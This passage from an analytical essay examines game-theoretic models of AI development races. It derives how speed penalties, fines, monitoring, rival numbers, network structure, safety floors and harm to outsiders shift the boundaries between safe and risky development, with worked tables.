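Penalties can also come from outside the race. Han and colleagues' paper on safety pledges models an institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, that slows risky developers down. In the version without pledges, the institution cuts the speed of every risky developer from s to s − s_β, however small the risk. A real regulator might do this by suspending a licence or ordering extra reviews. Han and colleagues point out that this amounts to making the safety pledge compulsory, since any developer that takes risks can be punished.

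The institution imposes this penalty, so no developer has to give anything up to impose it. The population therefore consists only of always-safe and always-risky developers, with no penalisers for ordinary safe developers to displace. A penaliser slows only the risky developer it is racing, whereas the institution also slows two risky developers who are racing each other. The model omits the institution's enforcement costs.

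Han and colleagues tried speed penalties of 0.5 and 1, with β set to 1 so that developers almost always copied whoever earned more. Both penalties suppressed risky development in the innovation zone. The smaller penalty suppressed it less, but was also less effective in the dilemma zone.

### The condition for overshooting

Han and colleagues plot these results without giving a formula. The condition below follows from their published payoffs for a short race, but they do not state it.

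Let t = s − s_β be the speed of a risky developer after the penalty. As before, we measure payoffs in units of B/W and ignore ordinary income. Two safe developers still earn 1/2 each. The other payoffs depend on whether the slowed developer is still faster than a safe one. In their earlier paper on incentives, Han and colleagues set out who gets the prize in each case.

| Speed after the penalty | Safe against risky | Risky against safe | Risky against risky |
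|---|---|---|---|
| **t above 1** | 0 | (1 − p_r) × t | (1 − p_r) × t/2 |
| **t equal to 1** | 1/2 | (1 − p_r)/2 | (1 − p_r)/2 |
| **t between 0 and 1** | 1 | 0 | (1 − p_r) × t/2 |

In the top row, the risky developer still wins, only later. Safe development passes the risk-dominance test if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r) × 3t/2, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3t).

This is the original selection boundary with t in place of s. A penalised race with a speed of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 therefore has the same selected behaviour as an unpenalised race with a speed of 1.5.

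In the second row, the two developers tie. A safe developer gets 1/2 against either kind of rival and a risky developer gets (1 − p_r)/2, so safe development passes whenever there is any risk. With the example values, the risk must exceed about 2%, because risky developers save the cost of precautions. In the third row, the safe developer wins the whole prize, and safe development passes at every level of risk. The same holds if t is zero or negative, since the risky developer then never finishes.

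A penalty suppresses beneficial risk-taking if it moves the selection boundary below the welfare boundary, 1 − 1/s. For values of s up to 3, this happens once the risky developer has lost its whole speed advantage:

s_β ≥ s − 1.

If s is greater than 3, the penalty can overshoot while the risky developer is still the faster of the two. Setting 1 − 1/(3t) below 1 − 1/s gives t < s/3, or

s_β > 2s/3.

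For example, a penalty of 4.5 cuts the risky developer's speed from s = 6 to 1.5. Safe development then spreads when the probability of disaster is above 0.78, although developers as a group gain from taking risks up to a probability of 0.83. A penalty of 5 or more removes the rest of the beneficial risk-taking.

Applied to the two penalties that Han and colleagues tried, the condition gives these boundaries:

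| Speed of risky development (s) | Innovation zone ends at | Safe selected above, no penalty | Safe selected above, penalty of 0.5 | Safe selected above, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The larger penalty removes the entire dilemma zone for speeds up to 2, and the smaller one does so for speeds up to 1.5. Both penalties also remove the innovation zone in the same races, which explains the trade-off that Han and colleagues observed. When s is 3 or less, no speed penalty can resolve the whole dilemma without also suppressing beneficial risk-taking, because both effects come from the same change in who wins the race.

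### A race with a speed of 1.5

For s = 1.5, the critical penalty is 0.5. With a penalty just below that, the risky developer is still slightly faster than a safe rival and takes the whole prize. The selection boundary falls only from 0.78 to 0.67, which leaves the dilemma unsolved for disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67. A penalty of 0.5 or more lowers the boundary to zero and makes every race safe.

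At a disaster probability of 10%, a penalty of 0.5 or more makes all risky developers safe but lowers their earnings from 0.675 to 0.5 each, a fall of 26%. The same penalty also resolves the dilemma and removes the delay before safe development spreads in the compliance zone. At a disaster probability of 90% and with a penalty of 1, a lone safe developer among 99 risky ones beats each rival it meets and earns about 102 per round. The risky developers earn about 2.7 from racing one another, so the safe one no longer has to wait for 17 others to become safe.

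The 0.5 figure depends on when the penalty starts. In Han and colleagues' payoffs for penalties by rivals, the first risky round goes unpunished. If the institution also acted one round late, the risky developer would begin with a lead of half a step. A penalty of exactly 0.5 would let it keep that lead to the end, so the penalty would have to be slightly above 0.505.

The model's rules also partly cause the sudden drop in the boundary from 0.67 to zero. A risky developer gets everything if it finishes in 99 rounds and nothing if it finishes in 101. Real races involve more luck, and a slightly slower firm often wins. Suppose that a penalty of 0.4 leaves the risky developer moving at 1.1, and that a safe rival wins about 35% of the time. The selection boundary would then be 0.33, which is also where the innovation zone ends. With enough luck in the race, some speed penalty would therefore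 lead developers to choose the better behaviour at every level of risk, though it would still slow down those who kept taking risks.

### Developers who switch and developers who slow down

A speed penalty can reduce welfare without making anyone safe. In the innovation zone, a penalty below the critical size leaves all developers risky but delays their prizes. With a penalty of 0.4 and a disaster probability of 10%, each earns

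0.9 × 1.1/2 = 0.495,

compared with 0.675 before. The average payoff has fallen by 27%, yet risky development is as common as ever.

Charts of how often developers take risks can't show this loss. Han and colleagues plot the frequency of risky development in the pledge paper, as Han does in his 2022 overview, and they identify over-regulation by a fall in that frequency. By their measure, a penalty of 0.4 at s = 1.5 does no damage in the innovation zone. By the average payoff, it does about as much damage as forcing everyone to be safe. (With ordinary income included, the slowed risky developers earn 51.3 per round, against 51 for safe ones and 69.3 for risky ones without a penalty.)

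The next table gives the average payoff at three levels of risk for s = 1.5. Safe developers always earn 0.5, so any other average means the population is still risky.

| Speed lost to the penalty | Safe selected above | Payoff at p_r = 0.1 | Payoff at p_r = 0.6 | Payoff at p_r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.78 | 0.675 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| **0.2** | 0.74 | 0.585 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| **0.4** | 0.70 | 0.495 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
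| **0.5 or more** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A moderate penalty helps only near the top of the dilemma zone, where a small deterrent is enough to make safe development spread. At a disaster probability of 60%, it lowers payoffs because developers take the same risk but wait longer for the prize. A regulator who chose a mild speed penalty as a compromise could therefore lower payoffs in the innovation zone and in most of the dilemma zone. Reducing the penalty to avoid over-regulation works only if the penalty is removed entirely or the race is risky enough for a small penalty to suffice.

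These figures assume that a slowed developer is as likely to suffer a disaster as a fast one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which going slower can reduce danger, because safety research continues and its results protect every later system. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If each laboratory faces the same limit on the share of computing power it devotes to research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. Slowing down does not always help in Gan's model. If the danger comes only from having a powerful system in use, and the monthly risk is constant before safety knowledge reduces it, taking longer increases exposure.

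If slower development were safer in Han and colleagues' model too, some speed penalties would reduce risk enough to make up for the lost speed. At a disaster probability of 30%, which is in the innovation zone, risky developers earn 0.525 each without a penalty. A penalty of 0.4, which slows them to a speed of 1.1, would raise that payoff only if it also cut the disaster probability below about 4.5%. At a disaster probability of 10%, the same penalty would lower their payoff even if it removed the risk entirely, because the slowed developers can earn at most 0.55 each, against 0.675 at full speed. Gan's mechanism therefore weakens the case against speed penalties near the top of the innovation zone but not where the risk is small.

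### Fines

A regulator can also take some of risky developers' winnings as a fine, without slowing them down. Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that a fine does not itself reduce social welfare, because it only transfers money. Slowing a developer delays the prize, and nobody receives what the developer loses.

In their original model, Han and colleagues used a small fine of this kind, under which a developer caught taking risks loses a round's income. The fine makes no difference in short races. In their later paper on incentives, they infer from this that only speed in relation to the probability of disaster matters in those races.

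The inference holds for fines of that size. If the institution detects risky development in every round, a risky developer keeps no ordinary income and its safe rival collects all of b. With the example values, this moves the selection boundary only from 77.5% to 76%, because the risky developer still wins a prize worth 150 per round. A fine set as a share of the prize has a much larger effect.

Let f be the fraction of the prize that a risky winner has to give up. A risky developer then earns (1 − p_r) × s(1 − f) against a safe rival and half as much against a risky one. A safe developer's payoffs do not change. Safe development passes the risk-dominance test when

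3s(1 − f)(1 − p_r) < 1.

At f = 2/3, the left-hand side becomes s(1 − p_r), and the condition becomes p_r > 1 − 1/s, which matches the welfare boundary. A fine of two thirds of the prize therefore makes safe development spread wherever it is better for developers as a group and leaves risky development in place everywhere else. Like the speed cut, the fine is unconditional, since every risky winner pays the same share of the prize whatever the risk.

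Two thirds is the right share for any value of s because it exactly cancels the risky developer's threefold advantage in the risk-dominance test. The test then depends only on how speed compares with risk, which also determines welfare.

A larger fine overshoots, though more gradually than a speed penalty. For s = 1.5:

- A fine of half the prize makes safe development spread above a disaster probability of 0.56, so part of the dilemma remains.
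- A fine of three quarters makes it spread above 0.11, which suppresses beneficial risk-taking between 0.11 and 0.33.
- A fine of seven ninths or more makes every race safe.

The boundary moves smoothly because a fine does not change who finishes first. As long as a slowed developer still wins, a speed penalty of s_β gives developers the same incentives as a fine of s_β/s. The penalty of 0.4 corresponds to a fine of about 27%. In both cases, a risky developer keeps 0.495 at a disaster probability of 10%, but with the fine, the regulator collects the 0.18 that the developer loses.

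### Who gets the money

The fine avoids over-regulation only if that money counts towards social welfare. At a disaster probability of 10%, a fine of two thirds takes 0.45 from each risky developer on average and leaves it with 0.225. Developers still take risks, because a safe developer among risky ones wins nothing, but they end up with less than half of what they would earn if all were safe. By developer welfare alone, this fine looks far worse than the speed penalty.

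If the regulator divided the revenue equally among all developers, the average payoff would return to 0.675. The refund would not affect behaviour, because developers compare their payoffs with one another and equal refunds would leave the differences unchanged. The money could instead benefit people outside the race, though developer welfare would then be lower. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that taxes on AI could pay for regulatory capacity or compensate those who bear its costs.

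The model also assumes that developers stay in the race however little they earn, but a real firm that expected to keep 0.225 might prefer to do something else. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar danger in a model of a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In that model, minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy studies standards rather than fines, and everyday failures such as bad advice rather than catastrophes, but a fine that took most of the winnings could have the same effect. Without a refund, it could stop beneficial projects from starting.

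A regulator would also have to know what the prize is worth. The profits from dominating a market arrive over many years, and it is hard to tell how much of them a firm owes to finishing first. Faivre and Cen list measurement among the difficulties of taxing AI, along with the possibility that activity moves elsewhere. Some laws cap fines at a percentage of turnover, which is easier to calculate, but that amount may be a very different percentage of the prize.

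### How large a fine has to be

The required fine is large because, in a short race, winning is worth much more than safety precautions cost. In the example, precautions cost 100 over the whole race, while two thirds of the prize is about 6,667 for a risky developer who wins alone and about 3,333 for each of two who tie.

Much smaller penalties are enough when there is no race. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study from Han's research group, models repeated dealings between the creators of AI systems and their users. A creator either pays a cost c to make its system safe, or saves that cost and faces a penalty v, which represents fines or liability and is subtracted from its payoff. In the model, safe and widely used systems emerge when v is greater than c and users can afford to check on creators at least occasionally. The penalty only has to exceed the saving because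 skipping precautions saves a creator money but does not help it beat a rival.

Such a fine can also be too high. Suppose that precautions cost a creator 5 and that an unsafe system is worth 2 less to a user than a safe one. A fine of 6 would make creators who always find a customer spend 5 to prevent a loss of 2. With a fine of 2, equal to the loss, they would skip the precautions, which is cheaper overall. Bashir and colleagues don't examine this case, since they treat safe and widely adopted systems as the only desirable outcome. A rule that sets fines just above the cost of compliance can therefore over-regulate, even without a race.

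The right penalty also depends on how the regulator charges it. If every risky developer who finishes without a disaster pays the same flat sum, whether it wins alone or ties, that sum would have to be half the prize to reproduce the welfare boundary. A sole winner would then keep half the prize, and two risky developers who tied would keep nothing.

### What the regulator can see

All these results assume that the institution identifies every risky developer. If it catches only some, a larger fine can compensate. When developers respond to average payoffs, catching 80% of risky winners and fining them five sixths of the prize has the same effect as catching all of them and fining them two thirds. If the institution catches fewer than two thirds, the fine has to exceed the prize, and a firm with few other assets could not pay it.

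A speed penalty requires evidence while the race is still going on, whereas a regulator can impose a fine afterwards. But imperfect detection can make a harsh speed penalty less excessive. Suppose the regulator catches each risky developer with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and then slows it for the whole race. With s = 1.5 and a penalty of 1, certain detection makes every race safe. If the detection probability is about 46%, a risky developer has a better than even chance of escaping the penalty and beating a safe rival. Safe development then spreads only when the disaster probability exceeds 0.33, as a regulator concerned with developer welfare would want.

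The penalty still slows the developers it catches. At a disaster probability of 10%, the average payoff under this partial enforcement is about 0.58, above the 0.5 of an all-safe population but below the 0.675 developers would earn with no penalty or a fully refunded fine.

The fractions of two thirds and one half also apply only to races between two developers, because the safe developer's disadvantage changes with the number of rivals. They are meant to match a welfare boundary that counts only losses to developers. If a disaster also injures customers or bystanders, some of the risk-taking in the innovation zone is no longer beneficial, and a penalty that stops it may not be excessive.

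## How race length, rivals and roles change the result

In a long race, the prize is worth far less per round than ordinary sales. Han and colleagues usually set the length at a million rounds, so the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, compared with 4 from ordinary sales. Only the ratio of the prize to the number of rounds matters, so a 100-round race for a prize of 1 gives the same results. The long race therefore also describes a market in which finishing first adds little to ordinary income, even though a million weekly rounds would take about 19,000 years.

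### Detection in long races

When the prize is negligible, developers live on their sales, so the original model's detection probability, p_fo, matters a great deal. A detected developer loses its sales for that round, because customers refuse its product. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster probability of 10%, the payoffs per round are these:

| | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-risky rival |
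|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **Always risky** | 1.08 | 1.35 |

A safe developer with a risky rival gets the whole benefit of 4 in half the rounds and 1.6 in the others, so it averages 2.8 before paying for precautions. Two risky developers lose all their sales in the quarter of rounds when both are detected. They share 4 in the rest, so each averages 1.5, or 1.35 after allowing for the risk of disaster.

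Developers would earn more if all of them took risks (1.35 each) than if all were safe (1.0 each). But safe development is risk-dominant, because 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 exceeds 1.08 + 1.35 = 2.43. Copying therefore leads developers to be safe even though they would earn more as a group by taking risks, which is the reverse of the dilemma in the short race. This happens because a safe developer picks up the sales that a detected rival loses.

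The test is a rougher guide here than in short races, because whichever behaviour is rare does better. A lone risky developer among safe ones earns 1.08 while they earn 1.0, and a lone safe developer among risky ones earns 1.8 while they earn 1.35. If new behaviours appeared often, the population would settle at about 85% safe and 15% risky, with an average payoff of 1.12, still well below the 1.35 earned when almost everyone is risky.

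The reversal sets in gradually as races get longer. With a detection probability of 0.5 and the other example values, the welfare boundary happens to stay at 0.33 for every race length, while the selection boundary falls:

| Race length (rounds) | Prize per round | Safe selected above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0 |

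In races of fewer than 10,000 rounds, some developers take risks that leave them all worse off. In longer races, some develop safely even when taking risks would benefit them all. At exactly 10,000 rounds, copying leads developers to the behaviour that is better for them all, whatever the level of risk.

### When less monitoring raises developer welfare

Detection works as an unconditional sanction: a risky developer that is caught loses its sales however small the actual danger, so detection can over-regulate a long race. At a disaster probability of 10%, lowering the detection probability from 50% to 40% makes risky development the selected behaviour and raises the average payoff from 1.0 to 1.51. With no monitoring, the payoff reaches 1.8. Part of the gain comes from the change in behaviour and part from the sales that two risky developers no longer lose. Han and colleagues conclude that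 a regulator should promote risk-taking under these conditions in a long race.

Over-regulation gets worse when the consequences of detection last longer. Han and colleagues find that if a detected developer also loses its sales for a substantial share of the remaining rounds, a long race has the same outcome as if detection were certain in every round. A ruined reputation could therefore stop beneficial risk-taking even where detection is uncommon.

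Monitoring still helps when the risk is high. Without monitoring, at a 60% probability of disaster, two risky developers earn 0.8 each and two safe ones earn 1.0 each, yet always-risky developers still displace always-safe ones. A detection probability of about 5% is enough to reverse that. In Han and colleagues' simulations with conditional developers, average payoffs at high risk were greatest at an intermediate level of monitoring.

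Conditional developers matter more in a long race than in a short one, because a one-round head start gives almost no advantage in a race of a million rounds. By the published formula, they displace always-risky developers without any monitoring once the disaster probability exceeds 25%, although developers as a group gain from risk-taking up to 50%. As in short races, the formula leaves out a conditional developer's own chance of disaster. If it faced the same danger as its risky rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50%, the point at which the group stops gaining from risk-taking. The reversed dilemma at low levels of monitoring therefore comes from this simplification, but the one in the worked example, which involves always-safe developers, does not.

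The gain from risk-taking is also different in kind. In a long race, the welfare boundary is

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b(1 − p_fo²)],

which does not contain s. Two equally fast developers split the same sales at any speed, so risk-taking benefits them only by saving the cost of precautions. Without monitoring, the boundary is 2c/b, the share of a safe developer's sales income that precautions use up, or 50% in the example. Han and colleagues call the behaviour worth promoting here "speedy innovation", but in their own payoffs the speed contributes nothing to average earnings.

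Less monitoring also raises developers' income partly by keeping customers uninformed, and developer welfare excludes the resulting harm to customers. The long-race result is therefore a weaker argument against regulation than the short-race result, in which developers at least get the prize sooner.

### More rivals

Extra competitors make a short race harder for safe developers. Suppose N developers race and the winners divide the prize. In units of B/W, a safe developer earns 1/N if everyone else is safe and nothing if even one rival takes risks. A risky developer shares the prize only with other risky ones, so it earns (1 − p_r) × s when it is alone, half as much when there are two, and so on. The risk-dominance test adds these up over every possible mixture and gives

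p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For two developers, N × H_N is 3, which is the factor in the earlier boundary. For five it is 11.4.

The welfare boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because when all N developers behave alike, they split the prize N ways whether they are safe or risky. For s = 1.5, the zones change as follows. The last column gives the share of the prize that a regulator would have to take from risky winners to make the two boundaries coincide, using the reasoning about fines from the two-developer race.

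| Developers | Innovation zone ends at | Safe selected above | Fine that matches the welfare boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 97% |

As the number of rivals grows, the compliance zone disappears, and the dilemma zone takes over almost all of it. At a disaster probability of 90%, two developers who copy whatever succeeds would end up safe, but five would keep taking risks and earn 15% of what they could earn if all were safe. The argument for some penalty in short races is therefore stronger when there are more rivals.

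However, a blanket speed penalty is no more precise in a crowded market. With five developers and s = 1.5, a penalty just under 0.5 lowers the selection boundary only from 0.94 to 0.91, because the risky developers still win. A penalty of 0.5 or more still makes every race safe.

In long races, more rivals have the opposite effect on the argument. Developers split a market of fixed size, but each bears the full cost of its own precautions, so safe development becomes unprofitable when there are too many of them. With b = 4 and c = 1, four safe developers would earn nothing and five would each lose 0.2 per round. Han and colleagues raise b to 6 for their five-developer simulations, so each safe developer earns 0.2. Without monitoring, developers in that case do better if all take risks than if all are safe, up to a disaster probability of 83%. Much of this follows from assuming that new entrants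 bring in no new customers.

There is little direct evidence on the effect of group size. In language-model races with three, four and five participants, Pham and colleagues found that the share of risky moves did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. They describe this pattern, which differed from model to model, as exploratory.

### Markets with several winners

In all of these short races, the first to finish takes everything, which may be wrong for AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda whose lead author also led the original race papers, concedes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all contests. It notes that openly released models already coexist with commercial ones and serve different uses at different prices. Developers may also cooperate, for instance by testing one another's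 systems or agreeing to share exceptional profits.

A small change to the two-developer model shows what a second winner would do. Let a safe developer that finishes behind a risky one receive a share q of the prize, with the rest going to the risky one. Safe development then passes the risk-dominance test when

p_r > 1 − (1 + 2q) / [s(3 − 2q)].

For s = 1.5, the upper boundary of the dilemma zone is 0.78 if the runner-up gets nothing, 0.60 if it gets a quarter of the prize and 0.33 if it gets half. The welfare boundary stays at 0.33. Sharing the market therefore shrinks the dilemma zone but doesn't change the innovation zone, which weakens the case for penalties without reducing the harm a misplaced penalty would do.

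### Races on a network

In the basic model, every developer competes with all the others. Real firms compete with only some other firms, operate in different numbers of markets, and watch some rivals more closely than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020; journal version 2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues placed developers on networks to see whether these differences matter.

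Each developer races only its neighbours on the network, adds up its payoffs from all those races, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more in total. Every developer follows one of two strategies, always safe or always risky. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared the fully connected population with square grids, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and with uneven networks of 1,000 developers. Developers on the uneven networks have four neighbours on average, but most have few and a handful, called hubs, have a great many. In one version of these networks, a developer's neighbours are often neighbours of each other too.

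The grids gave almost the same results as the fully connected population. On the uneven networks, risky development became much less common in the dilemma zone of the short race, especially when neighbours were closely linked, though it did not vanish. In long races, these networks also made beneficial risk-taking more common, which reduced the need to promote it. Some of the extra risk-taking went past the point where it benefited developers.

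The payoffs may explain why hubs favour safety in a short race. At a disaster probability of 50%, a risky hub surrounded by safe neighbours earns about 76 per round from each race, so its neighbours copy it, and its payoff then falls to about 38. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it keeps earning 51 per round from each of its many races. In the innovation zone, two risky developers earn more than two safe ones, so hubs don't have this reason to favour safety.

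The effect depends on developers comparing total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the uneven networks behaved much like the even ones. If firms judge a rival by its profit per market rather than its overall size, an uneven network offers little protection.

To find out whom a regulator should target, Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, this sharply reduced risky development among everyone else. In the innovation zone, the reduction was much more gradual, and most of the others kept taking risks. Targeting hubs is therefore a possible alternative to a blanket penalty when the regulator is unsure of the risk, because it reduces risky development most where safety is needed. In a fully connected population, making 10%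 of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

In a short race, making too few hubs permanently safe did not work, even when those hubs were sped up or heavily funded. In a long race, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This happened even at a disaster probability of 10%, where developers would have earned more by taking risks, so a regulator who mistook a long race for a short one could over-regulate an entire industry by constraining one firm. The simulations also assume that the hubs comply, and they include no cost of ensuring this.

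### Producers and specialists

AI firms often supply one another, so a safety rule for one can change what another does. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, July 2026) studies a producer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. Unlike a race model, its analysis includes no rivals and no prize for speed. It is mainly about the opposite error to over-regulation, a safety rule so weak that it makes products less safe.

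The producer first chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist can then add to both but cannot reduce either. The producer and specialist share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the producer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety or performance brings in revenue of 1, which the firms split equally, and raising either quality by x costs x². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Working through the same payoffs with different floors gives these results:

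| Safety floor | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 for the producer | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 for the producer, 1.0 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A floor of 0.4 for the specialist lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product exceeded that level without it. The producer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself if necessary, so it can stop investing in safety, save the cost and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then does just enough to comply. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety in the same way. A floor of 0.6 would raise safety, but the specialist would bear the whole cost.

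Floors for both firms work better because each firm spends too little without them. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue, so both would gain if both did more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. A floor of 0.5 for the producer and 1.0 for the specialist commits both to doing more, which doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by about 17%. Customers pay for safety in this model, whereas precautions in the innovation zone of a race bring in no revenue, and no penalty there could raise developers' average earnings.

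Laufer and colleagues prove that some floors backfire whenever costs have this quadratic form and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, some floors still backfired when the firms negotiated their shares of the revenue. Only a narrow range of floors backfired, with modest effects, while a wider range benefited both firms. A floor for the producer alone never backfired. Very strict floors led the firms to abandon the product, so over-regulation can occur in this model too.

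These results show what can happen, and Laufer and colleagues warn against reading them as policy advice or measurements of existing laws. The proofs cover one producer and one specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition among producers might reduce backfiring, because specialists would have reason to choose a producer that had already invested in safety.

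## Harm to outsiders and shared catastrophe

The innovation zone ends at 1 − 1/s, where developers as a group stop gaining from risk. This boundary doesn't account for harm to anyone else. An untested surgical robot that fails may injure patients as well as ruin its maker, and counting the harm to patients justifies some penalties that otherwise look like over-regulation.

### Harm to people outside the race

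Suppose that a disaster costs outsiders h for every 1 of the prize that it costs the developer. Han and colleagues have no such quantity in their model, but its effect follows from their payoffs for a short race. As before, we can ignore ordinary income and count in units of B/W. Two safe developers earn 1 between them per round. Two risky developers earn (1 − p_r) × s between them, while outsiders lose h × p_r × s on average. Risky development is better for everyone taken together when

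s × [1 − p_r × (1 + h)] > 1,

which rearranges to

p_r < (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h).

If the probability of disaster is 25%, s is 1.5 and h is 1, two risky developers earn 1.125 between them, which is more than they would earn by being safe. But outsiders lose 0.375, which reduces the total to 0.75. A penalty that made both developers safe would improve total welfare, although it would be over-regulation if we counted only the developers.

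The table shows how quickly the limit falls for s = 1.5. The last column applies if developers have to compensate outsiders in full.

| Outside harm ratio (h) | Risky development benefits everyone together below | Safe selected above | Safe selected above, if developers pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

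Without compensation, harm to outsiders has no effect on developers' behaviour, because developers copy whoever earns more and the harm doesn't reduce any developer's earnings. The dilemma zone therefore expands downwards into what used to be the innovation zone.

The innovation zone never disappears, because for any finite h some risk is low enough to be worth taking. For the two advertising firms, with a $10 million market and a 10% chance of ruin, skipping the tests remains better overall unless a disaster would cost outsiders more than about $23 million. An advertising tool is unlikely to cause that much damage, but a surgical robot might easily do so.

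These figures assume that when two developers tie, each puts outsiders at risk of half the damage, just as each stands to lose half the prize. If either could do the full damage alone, h would count twice, and the limit at h = 1 would be 0.11 instead of 0.17.

Compensating victims makes the harm reduce developers' own earnings. Safe development is then risk-dominant when p_r is above (1 − 1/(3s)) / (1 + h). This threshold is always higher than the threshold for everyone's combined welfare, so in a short race between two developers, full compensation never suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial overall. Part of the dilemma remains because the winner still takes the whole prize. Developers must also be able to pay. A firm that has just lost everything it gained in the race may have little left for its victims, and a firm that expects to be unable to pay has less reason to be careful.

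Outsiders also gain from new products. Suppose that a finished product is worth u to them for every 1 of the prize, however its developer made it, and that a disaster destroys this benefit along with the prize. The limit becomes

(1 − 1/s) / [1 + h/(1 + u)].

A large benefit to outsiders offsets some of the harm to them. With h at 9, raising u from 0 to 9 raises the limit from 0.03 to 0.18. But no benefit of this kind can raise it above 1 − 1/s, because outsiders, like developers, gain by getting the product sooner and lose it altogether in a disaster. This ceiling goes away only if outsiders could still get the product on time from someone else after a disaster. In that case, with no harm to outsiders and u at 1, the limit would be 0.67.

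### What finishing sooner is worth

All of these limits assume that finishing 1.5 times as fast is worth 1.5 times as much, because they average payoffs per round. But for a firm seeking a single prize, finishing faster only gets it the same prize earlier.

How much that is worth depends on how heavily the firm discounts the future. Suppose that safe development takes T years, that the prize is a single payment, and that developers discount it at a rate of r a year. Risky development brings the payment forward by T × (1 − 1/s) years. Developers as a group gain from it when

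p_r < 1 − e^(−r × T × (1 − 1/s)).

If the prize is ten years away and the discount rate is 3%, risky development at s = 1.5 delivers it three years and four months sooner. That makes it worth about 10.5% more, so the limit is about 0.095. For a race of 100 weeks, the gain is 33 weeks and the limit is about 0.02. Dividing by 1 + h again brings in outside harm:

| Value of speed, for s = 1.5 | Limit at h = 0 | Limit at h = 1 | Limit at h = 9 |
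|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs averaged per round** | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| **Single prize, 10 years away, 3% a year** | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| **Single prize, 100 weeks away, 3% a year** | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Developers would still race. If they copied whoever had the larger discounted total, the selection boundary for the ten-year race would fall only from 0.78 to 0.70, because a safe developer still wins nothing against a risky one. Most of the innovation zone would become part of the dilemma zone. At a 20% risk, a penalty that Han and colleagues would count as over-regulation would benefit the developers themselves.

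Speed can also be worth more than the model assumes. A start-up whose investors want a 20% annual return would accept a disaster probability of up to 49% in the ten-year race. Obsolescence has a similar effect. If a product will be obsolete twelve years from now, a safe developer that finishes in ten years sells it for two years, and a risky one sells it for more than five. Even with no discounting, the highest acceptable disaster probability is then about 63%. A permanent benefit, such as a cure that saves the same number of lives every year, is closer to the single prize, because finishing earlier adds only a few years of benefit at the start.

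### Risk shared among the racers

Han and colleagues mention possible repercussions for "the other participants or society as a whole" in their main text, but the supplement to which they refer readers covers only the other participants. There, when a risky developer suffers a disaster, its safe rival loses a fraction γ of its own payoff, where 0 means the disaster harms only the risky developer and 1 means the rival loses its entire payoff too.

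Sharing the disaster makes almost no difference in a short race. A safe developer with a risky rival already loses the prize, so the disaster can take away only its ordinary income. With the example values and a disaster probability of 60%, full sharing cuts that income from 0.6 to 0.24 per round, while two safe developers still earn 51 each. Neither boundary moves, and Han and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to collective risk.

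That conclusion is narrow because the payoff to two risky developers does not include γ, so neither loses anything when the other has a disaster. The welfare boundary compares a population of only safe developers with one of only risky developers, so safe and risky developers never meet in either. Sharing of this kind therefore cannot move the boundary, however large the damage. Harm to outsiders does move it, because they suffer most when every developer takes risks.

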